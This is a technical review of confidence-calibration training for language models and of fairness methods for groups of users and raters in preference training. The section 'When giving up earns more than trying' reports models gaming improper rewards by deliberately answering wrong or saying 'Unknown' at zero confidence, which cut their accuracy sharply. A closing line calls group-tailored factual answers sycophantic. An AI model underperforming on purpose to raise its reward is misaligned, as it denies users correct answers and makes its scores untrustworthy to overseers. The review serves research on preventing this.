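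The Brier penalty works here because it never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence $q$ approaches zero. If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, a right answer earns $1+\ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Raising the reward for correctness only lowers the chance of being correct below which the deliberately wrong answer does better. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

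They trained Qwen2.5-7B in two settings. The first used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so that some questions were hard to answer from the text. The second used 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: untrained | Right-or-wrong | RLCR | ECE: untrained | Right-or-wrong | RLCR |
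|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | three maths datasets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Big-Math | five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the model's Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as one would expect if its stated confidence was almost always 100%. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21. A constant confidence of 62% would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from better calibration and only a little from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

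Another measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. RLCR raised it from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge the right-or-wrong model's answers. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to RLCR's. On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR's clearest advantage over the classifier was on unfamiliar datasets after HotpotQA training, with an ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58.

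The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the right-or-wrong model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Scoring each answer separately didn't make confidence coherent across answers. When only one answer can be right, the confidences in different answers should add up to at most 1. After RLCR training, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on other datasets, though the excess was smaller than after right-or-wrong training. Puri and colleagues measure this kind of error by comparing the total confidence in a set of mutually exclusive answers with how often the set contains the correct one.

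### The cost in accuracy

RLCR's optimum doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but other groups' training runs did lose some. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately with RLCR and with a right-or-wrong reward, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. When the models had to state a confidence, accuracy averaged 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with the right-or-wrong reward. The right-or-wrong model reached 60.4% when its confidence was read from token probabilities instead, so some of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from having to state a confidence.

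In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B lost two points on mathematics. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 59.5% to 52.1%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between gradients. An overconfident model can become better calibrated by producing its high-confidence responses less often. If those responses are also more often correct, accuracy falls. This is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it.

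Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Their method reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

### When giving up earns more than trying

Tan and colleagues generalised RLCR to any reward that gives $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If the reward is proper, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong if and only if a wrong answer earns more than a right one at the lowest confidence allowed.

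RLCR only just avoids rewarding deliberate failure, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1, and a model earns more on average by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the full log score instead of the Brier penalty, that threshold is about 65%.

They tested these predictions on small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some sources at random.

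| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log score at 0.19 weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy fell by 16% of its original value on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it is least likely to get right. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Lowering the weight of the log score to 0.19 prevented this in practice. In theory, the objective still favors giving up at that weight when the chance of being right is very low, and Tan and colleagues suggest limiting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 to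 prevent this.

The theory did not predict when models would find the exploit. The doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, another mathematics dataset, but barely changed it on Big-Math, even on hard questions that the model got right only 32% of the time. Passing the check didn't guarantee good accuracy. One reward that passes, worth $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, reached only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% for a reward for correctness alone.

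That reward also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with an even chance of being right, stating 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.055 and stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032, whereas RLCR's expected reward falls by 0.04 either way. Both expected rewards are highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the difference matters only when a model states some other value. Across three small models, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less of it, except in one case where many outputs had an invalid format.

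Lee and Lee tried to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions. In their method, RL-ARC, the model states a confidence $c_r$ in its reasoning and a confidence $c_a$ in its answer. The reward is RLCR's reward minus a penalty, which is $\lambda_+(c_a-c_r)^2$ for a correct answer and $\lambda_-c_r^2$ for a wrong one. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, this lowered ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other tasks. Accuracy was 56.5% on mathematics and 47.3% on other tasks, each within half a percentage point of right-or-wrong training.

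The two added terms make the reward slightly improper. If both have weight $\lambda$, the best answer confidence is

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and an even chance of being right, this is 0.44. The bias probably doesn't explain the result, although it could lower ECE by offsetting overconfidence. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, which leaves the best $c_a$ at $p$, ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.15. Training the model to express less confidence in faulty reasoning may also have lowered its confidence in the resulting answers.

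### When minimising a proper loss produces calibration

Over all possible predictors, a proper loss is lowest when every stated probability matches the true probability. Real models can represent only some predictors, and the one with the lowest loss among them may not be calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to one number $x$. Half the examples have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, one half when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

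No S-shaped curve can match these steps. The true rate is 50% where the best curve predicts 80%, and 100% where it predicts 90%. Logistic regression can represent a constant prediction of 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss than the best curve.

Błasiok and colleagues show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. If a model assigns 80% to cases where the true rate is 50%, replacing every 80% with 50% lowers the loss. If no such replacement lowers the loss, every probability already matches the true rate among the cases that receive it. A model can meet this condition without being close to the best possible predictor.

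They also prove a version for approximate calibration. It considers only gradual adjustments, where the correction changes no faster than the stated probability. They measure error with smooth calibration error, which avoids the jumps of ECE. Its square is at most the largest reduction in squared loss that such adjustments could achieve. For example, if these adjustments could lower the Brier score by no more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

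A large network can plausibly meet this condition, because it can represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers. If training left no easy improvement, little miscalibration would remain. But the condition applies to the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their low training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer models do better because they train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal.

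The same reasoning may explain RLCR's results. On HotpotQA, training could correct any systematic gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and ECE fell to 0.03. Nothing in training corrected such gaps on other datasets, where ECE was still 0.21.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for particular users. Suppose it gives each answer 70% confidence, and is right 90% of the time in English and 50% in Swahili. With equal numbers of questions in each language, its overall calibration error is zero, but English speakers trust it too little and Swahili speakers too much.

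Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to both the Swahili group and the medical group. When accuracy differs between groups, a model cannot meet this requirement by always stating its average accuracy. Multicalibration does not require equal accuracy across groups, and it can conflict with a requirement for equal error rates.

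Requiring calibration within each group on a list does not ensure it within other groups, including combinations of those listed. Suppose accuracy is 90% on English medical and Swahili legal questions, and 50% on English legal and Swahili medical ones, with equal numbers of each. A constant confidence of 70% is then calibrated for both languages and both subjects, but wrong by 20 points on all four combinations. A developer can add the combinations to the list, but each group needs enough answers at each confidence level to measure accuracy. A hundred groups with ten confidence levels give a thousand cells, one for each group at each level, and even with 100 answers in a cell, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of five points.

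Calibration error within a group is measured over many examples, but training with a proper scoring rule, which scores each example separately, can in principle achieve multicalibration, meaning calibration within every group. The argument about adjusting outputs extends to groups, because a model is calibrated in every group if no adjustment based on its output and the example's group lowers the expected loss. A model that can't recognise a group, or has seen little data from it, may miss an adjustment that would lower the loss. Adding an explicit group-level term could then focus training on reducing that group's error, though it can't supply the missing information.

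### Population-level terms against proper scoring rules

No published experiment appears to compare a population-level calibration term with a proper scoring rule in the alignment training of a language model. The closest direct test uses image classifiers. In *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They compared several losses, including cross-entropy (the log score), the Brier score, and cross-entropy with an added term called maximum mean calibration error (MMCE).

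MMCE is a population-level term. *ESD* (2023) explains that MMCE avoids the jumps at ECE's bin boundaries by replacing the bins with a kernel, a function that measures how close two confidences are. The developer has to choose the kernel's width. An alternative, soft-binned ECE, requires choosing the number of bins and how much they overlap.

The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the four networks, before and after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidences with one number fitted on separate data.

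| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, scaled | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.3 | 1.3 | 17.7 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy and MMCE | 4.4 | 1.4 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Brier score | 3.9 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 4.0 |

Before scaling, the Brier score had lower ECE than MMCE in all eight combinations of network and dataset. After scaling, MMCE had lower ECE in six of the eight, usually by less than a point. Adding MMCE to cross-entropy changed ECE little, before or after scaling, possibly because a network that fits its training images almost perfectly has almost no calibration error on them for MMCE to correct. Lin and colleagues' own per-example loss, which weights each image's cross-entropy gradient by its Brier score, had the lowest ECE before scaling, averaging 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on CIFAR-100.

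MMCE may not be the best population-level term. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2022) reports lower ECE with a different batch-level term, which worked best with batches of 64 or 128. The test is also weak evidence about language models, which state their confidence in words and can choose which answer to give.

Two experiments on language models set confidence targets from several answers, but all the answers respond to the same prompt, so both objectives are per-example under the separability test. Ma and colleagues compared targets for stated confidence, including whether the answer was correct (the individual target) and the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the prompt (the group target). The individual target gave an ECE of 0.138 and accuracy of 58.7%, while the group target gave an ECE of 0.209 and accuracy of 60.5%. The group target is less noisy, but it assigns the same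 confidence to right and wrong answers to a question. Their final method mixes the two targets. The individual and group versions both penalise the absolute gap between stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule for individual outcomes, so the comparison can't show how the group target would fare against the Brier score.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by how much several sampled answers to a question agree, instead of using the model's stated confidence. It adds an agreement reward to the reward for correctness. A right answer earns more if the other answers agree with it, and a wrong one earns more if they disagree. The agreement reward has its own degenerate solution, because eight different wrong answers earn as much as eight identical right ones. When it was the only reward, accuracy fell from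 19% to about 3%.

Combined with the correctness reward, Yu and colleagues' method gave a lower average ECE than RLCR on all three models they tested, for example 0.108 compared with 0.163 on Llama-3.1-8B. But they computed their method's confidence from 16 sampled answers and RLCR's from a single response. They also report that RLCR drifts towards a nearly constant confidence, citing an AUROC below the untrained model's. That comparison has the same flaw, because they measured the untrained model's confidence from 16 samples. When Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training, RLCR raised AUROC.

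## Fairness between groups of users and raters

Calibration within every group is one definition of equal treatment, but a developer may also want an assistant to act the same way towards different groups. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests in English and 100 in Swahili, and should refuse the harmful ones.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
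| Harmless requests refused | 8 of 80 | 9 of 90 |
| All requests refused | 26% | 18% |
| Refusals that were right | 69% | 50% |

Write $\hat Y=1$ for a refusal, $Y=1$ for a harmful request and $G$ for the user's group. Demographic parity requires the same refusal rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)$$

The assistant fails this requirement, with rates of 26% and 18%. Equalised odds compares the groups separately on harmful and on harmless requests:

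$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=b),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

The assistant meets this one, because in both languages it refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Worst-group loss is the average loss of the group that fares worst:

$$\max_g\;\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid G=g]$$

If every wrong decision costs 1, the worst-group loss is 0.10, since the assistant makes ten mistakes per hundred requests in each language.

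No single request can show a violation of any of these. If the assistant refuses one more harmless request in Swahili, it makes one more mistake, but the gap in refusal rates narrows from 8 points to 7. The same refusal violates equalised odds only because the assistant did not also become stricter in English. And if English speakers had an error rate of 0.15, correcting a mistake in Swahili would not change the worst-group loss.

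The last row of the table shows a conflict. The error rates match, but a refusal is much more likely to be justified in English. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a developer can't avoid this kind of mismatch. Their result concerns a score, such as an estimated probability that a request is harmful. Let $b_g$ be the share of harmful requests in group $g$, and suppose the score averages $s_1$ on harmful requests and $s_0$ on harmless ones, in both groups. If the score is calibrated within each group, its average there must equal $b_g$:

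$$b_g=b_gs_1+(1-b_g)s_0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{b_g}{1-b_g}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_1}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $s_0=0$ and $s_1=1$. In the example, the base rates are 20% in English and 10% in Swahili. A calibrated score that averages 0.1 on harmless requests in both languages must average 0.6 on harmful requests in English and 0.1 in Swahili, where it would be useless. Adding both requirements to a training objective doesn't remove the conflict, and the weights on the two terms only determine which requirement is relaxed.

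### How average reward favours the majority

The people who rate answers also form groups, and they may want different things. Say 90% of raters want answer A to a prompt and 10% want answer B, and a rater gets a reward of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. If the model gives A with probability $q$, the average reward is

$$0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.8q$$

The average reward is highest when the model always gives A, the answer the 90% majority prefers. The average is then 0.9, and the minority's reward is 0. If the model gives A with probability $q$, the worse-off group's reward is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is highest when the model gives each answer half the time. Both groups then get 0.5, so the average falls to 0.5.

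There are options in between. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, work with a family of objectives from social choice theory. If group $g$ has weight $\alpha_g$ and expected reward $u_g$, the objective is

$$\Big(\sum_g \alpha_g\,u_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1$$

At $p=1$ this is the average. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum and group sizes stop mattering. In the example, the best odds of A to B are $9^{1/(1-p)}$.

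| $p$ | Chance of answer A | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 90% | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| −∞ (worst group) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary preference training can produce anything from the first row to an even split, depending on the KL weight $\beta$, which is set for reasons unrelated to fairness. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to everyone's judgments scores A above B by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are $9^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ it gives A 90% of the time, and at $\beta=0.2$ it gives B, the minority's preferred answer, about once in 59,000 answers.

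### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group DRO gives every group a weight $w_g$, which it updates after each step:

$$w_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4 will have weights of 73% and 27% after twenty steps. Bai and colleagues treat the procedure as a game in which one player picks the model and the other picks the weights. In the convex case, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as $m\log m$, where $m$ is the number of groups, so going from 5 groups to 100 takes about 57 times as much data.

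Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with Group Relative Policy Optimization.) With $D_g$ for the preference pairs from group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

At each step the trainer draws one preference pair at random, raises the weight of that pair's group according to the pair's loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Large groups are drawn more often, so both updates include a factor of $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group. For example, a group with 10% of the data is drawn about once every ten steps and has a factor of 10.

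Ramesh and colleagues put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently. In the example of answers A and B, the model would not have to compromise. The weights determine how much training effort each group receives, which matters when some groups are harder to learn than others.

The test of the robust version used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The model was Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. For each question, the most popular option in a country was the preferred response and a random other option was the rejected one. Training used the squared loss of identity preference optimisation. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst group, and the losses of the five groups were closer together.

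The two groups that gained weight were already behind when preference training began. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, they were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets, so a lack of data wasn't why they were behind. Similarly, in simulations with a linear model where two groups were the same size but differed in their responses, the adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss, while weighting by group size changed nothing. Ramesh and colleagues say their method helps little when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

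The survey experiment also applies majority rule within each country. It treats an option that 51% of Egyptians chose as Egypt's preference, just as it would one that 95% chose. The robust objective helps keep a country's preference from being outweighed by those of other countries, but it doesn't protect the minority within a country.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Many preference datasets don't record which group a rater belongs to. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from the verdicts. They begin with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that makes that rater's verdicts most probable. They then retrain every reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle. With $r_u$ for the reward model of group $u$, the language model's objective is

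$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, the trainer finds the group with the lowest average reward and runs one ordinary reinforcement learning update using that group's reward model.

This is an aggregate term because it averages over prompts before taking the minimum over groups. If two prompts divide raters 90 to 10 in the same way, the model can always answer A on one and B on the other, and both groups average 0.5. If the objective took the minimum for each prompt separately, the model would have to mix A and B on each prompt, and the objective would pass the separability test.

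Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the performance gap between a model trained on one shared reward and the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They also measure how well a single reward model predicts the judgments of two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4.

| Ratio of raters | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
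|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 10:1, the reward model is less accurate than a coin toss for the smaller group. A developer who tested it on raters in the same ratio would see no sign of a problem, because its overall accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly better than the balanced model's 68.6%.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on three such pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 50 prompts with those it gave before this training. The table gives win rates for the group that was smaller in the unbalanced runs.

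| Pair of groups | MaxMin | One reward, raters 1:1 | One reward, raters 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

With one reward model and a 10:1 ratio, training left the smaller group worse off than no training. MaxMin looks far better, but Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained it on evenly divided raters, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where its advantage is 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

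The other experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority that wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. A review can be both short and positive, so neither group had to give anything up. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the harder case, in which one group's gain is another's loss.

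*MPO* (2025) lists two practical drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF: competing objectives can make training unstable, and using several reward models takes a lot of compute. The instability is unsurprising because MaxMin-RLHF optimizes only for whichever group is currently doing worst, a rule that Sagawa and colleagues had already found unstable in some of their tests of group DRO.

### When the minority is also rare in the data

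MaxMin-RLHF protects a group only as well as that group's reward model captures its preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's results worsened as its share fell, and it came near parity only when it supplied about 20% of the data. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. If a group supplies 1% of the data, its reward model has about ten times the error that the full dataset would give.

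The proposed remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, relies on the groups agreeing about some things. All groups share one layer of the reward model, $B$, which is trained on the whole dataset. Each group $u$ also has its own short vector of weights, $w_u$, on top of that layer, so its reward parameters are $Bw_u$. Training still maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the film task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive ones that were also fairly short. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted long, question-led explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards, which a real developer wouldn't have, gave the minority 0.808 on films and 0.415 on mathematics.

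| Minority's share of data | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On films, the shared layer helped at every percentage of the data. On mathematics, it helped up to 10%. Above that, MaxMin was ahead on both this score and win rate, although Mukherjee and colleagues write that SharedRep "dominates" on win rate. This pattern makes sense because borrowing from the majority helps when a group has few comparisons of its own but hurts once it has enough, particularly if the two groups want nearly opposite things. The mathematics results are also erratic, since MaxMin did better with 1% of the data than with 5%.

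The theory's error bound for each group is too strong because it depends on the size of the whole dataset, regardless of how much the group contributed. If a group contributed no comparisons, the data could not determine its $w_u$. The shared layer reduces how much data a developer needs from a minority group, but the developer still needs some.

### Two 2026 accounts of preference averaging

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that using a single reward model is procedurally unfair, regardless of how the trained model behaves, because a group's influence depends on how often it appears in the data. They simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters, some of whom wanted concise answers, some detailed ones and some technical ones. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of verdicts correctly, with a gap of 15.9 percentage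 points between the best-served and worst-served groups. Clustering the raters and fitting one reward model per cluster raised accuracy to 67.9% and reduced the gap to 9.6 points.

The experiment doesn't support the claim about frequency. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority, but each group had 20 raters, so that group's better result must have another cause. The experiment does show that averaging incompatible preferences can produce a reward model that is worse than chance at predicting what people want. The researchers didn't train a language model on these rewards.

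The policy update may also introduce bias. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that Group Relative Policy Optimization favours common preferences because it treats rewards from different kinds of user as interchangeable. The paper's method replaces the mean and standard deviation of rewards across attempts at a prompt with running values for the user's preference cluster.

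Their diagnosis is doubtful because, in their own formula, all the attempts in a group answer one prompt for one user, so the original mean never mixes clusters. Using the cluster's mean changes only the baseline, so the change in the objective comes from the divisor. Dividing by the cluster's usual spread of rewards, instead of the spread on the current prompt, gives more weight to prompts on which rewards vary widely. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way chose a user's next film from four candidates with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the standard algorithm. These figures are averages over users, so they don't show whether users with unusual tastes gained.

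### Does preference training even serve the average user?

So far, average reward has been criticized for neglecting minorities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether it also fails to achieve a high average utility. The paper assumes that every user has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers response $x$ to response $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. The larger $\kappa$ is, the more reliably users choose the response they like better. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that a method may deliver only half of the achievable average utility.

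Comparisons can mislead because they record which answer a person prefers, and they reflect how much only indirectly, through noise in people's choices. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.1 from answer A and 0 from B, while 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. If $\kappa=50$, people almost always choose the answer they prefer, so A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model favours it. The distortion is then $0.40/0.06 \approx 6.7$. If $\kappa=5$, the people who prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, so A wins 38% of comparisons and the reward model favours B.

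With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.53 at $\kappa=5$. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. That method looks for a distribution of responses that no other permitted distribution would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation have a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

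In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that the exponential result shouldn't be taken as a judgment of RLHF. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They trace the result to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the reference model would write. If $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model, then RLHF with capped rewards has distortion of order $\kappa B$ in a representative case, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order $\kappa$, which is the best possible up to a constant. They conclude in their plain-language summary that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down.

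The theorems are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and use no cap. In practice, the size of $B$ is what matters. A developer can keep $B$ small by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses. Comparisons of another model's responses are riskier because differences accumulate over a response. An average log-ratio of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens.

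*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the shortfall in terms of how much total welfare would change if one source of training data counted slightly more. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero over the sources, but the best weighting for welfare would make each of them zero. For example, the effects of three equally weighted sources could be +2, −1 and −1, which average to zero even though giving the first source more weight would increase total welfare.

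None of this protects a minority. In the example where raters split 90% to 10%, always giving A has a distortion of exactly 1, the best possible value, but the minority gets nothing. Oko and colleagues defend RLHF as a way to maximise average utility, which is a different aim from helping the worst-off group.

### Giving different groups different answers

We have to choose between 0.9 for the majority's answer and 0.5 for the compromise only because everyone gets the same model behaviour. If the assistant can identify who is asking, it can give A to one group and B to the other, and everybody gets 1.

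Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop this option in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If no user belongs to more than one group, a developer can solve a separate problem for each group. When groups overlap, ten of them can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. Their algorithm keeps one distribution of responses per group, combines the distributions for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, it achieves the optimal distortion limit within every group at once. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If that group has 1% of users, the total sample must be a hundred times as large as the sample needed for the same precision across the whole population.

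In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. Where members of a group share a favourite, the distortion approaches 1. Someone must specify the groups before training, and the assistant must have each user's group memberships when it answers.

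Coffee is an easy case because nobody is wrong about which coffee they like. If the groups are political and the question is factual, an assistant that gives each group its favourite answer is sycophantic.

### Testing assistants with paired prompts

A developer can test a finished assistant for unequal treatment by sending it pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue about the user or in political direction. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models the same requests under different user names and had a language model check the responses for harmful stereotypes. They found them in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for older models on some kinds of task. Requests for stories had some of the highest rates.

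Evidence that the user's name affects a model's answers comes from differences that run in one direction over many pairs. One differing pair proves little, because sampled answers often differ even when the name has no effect. A tester needs about 20,000 responses per group to detect a gap of one percentage point between rates near 50% at two standard errors.

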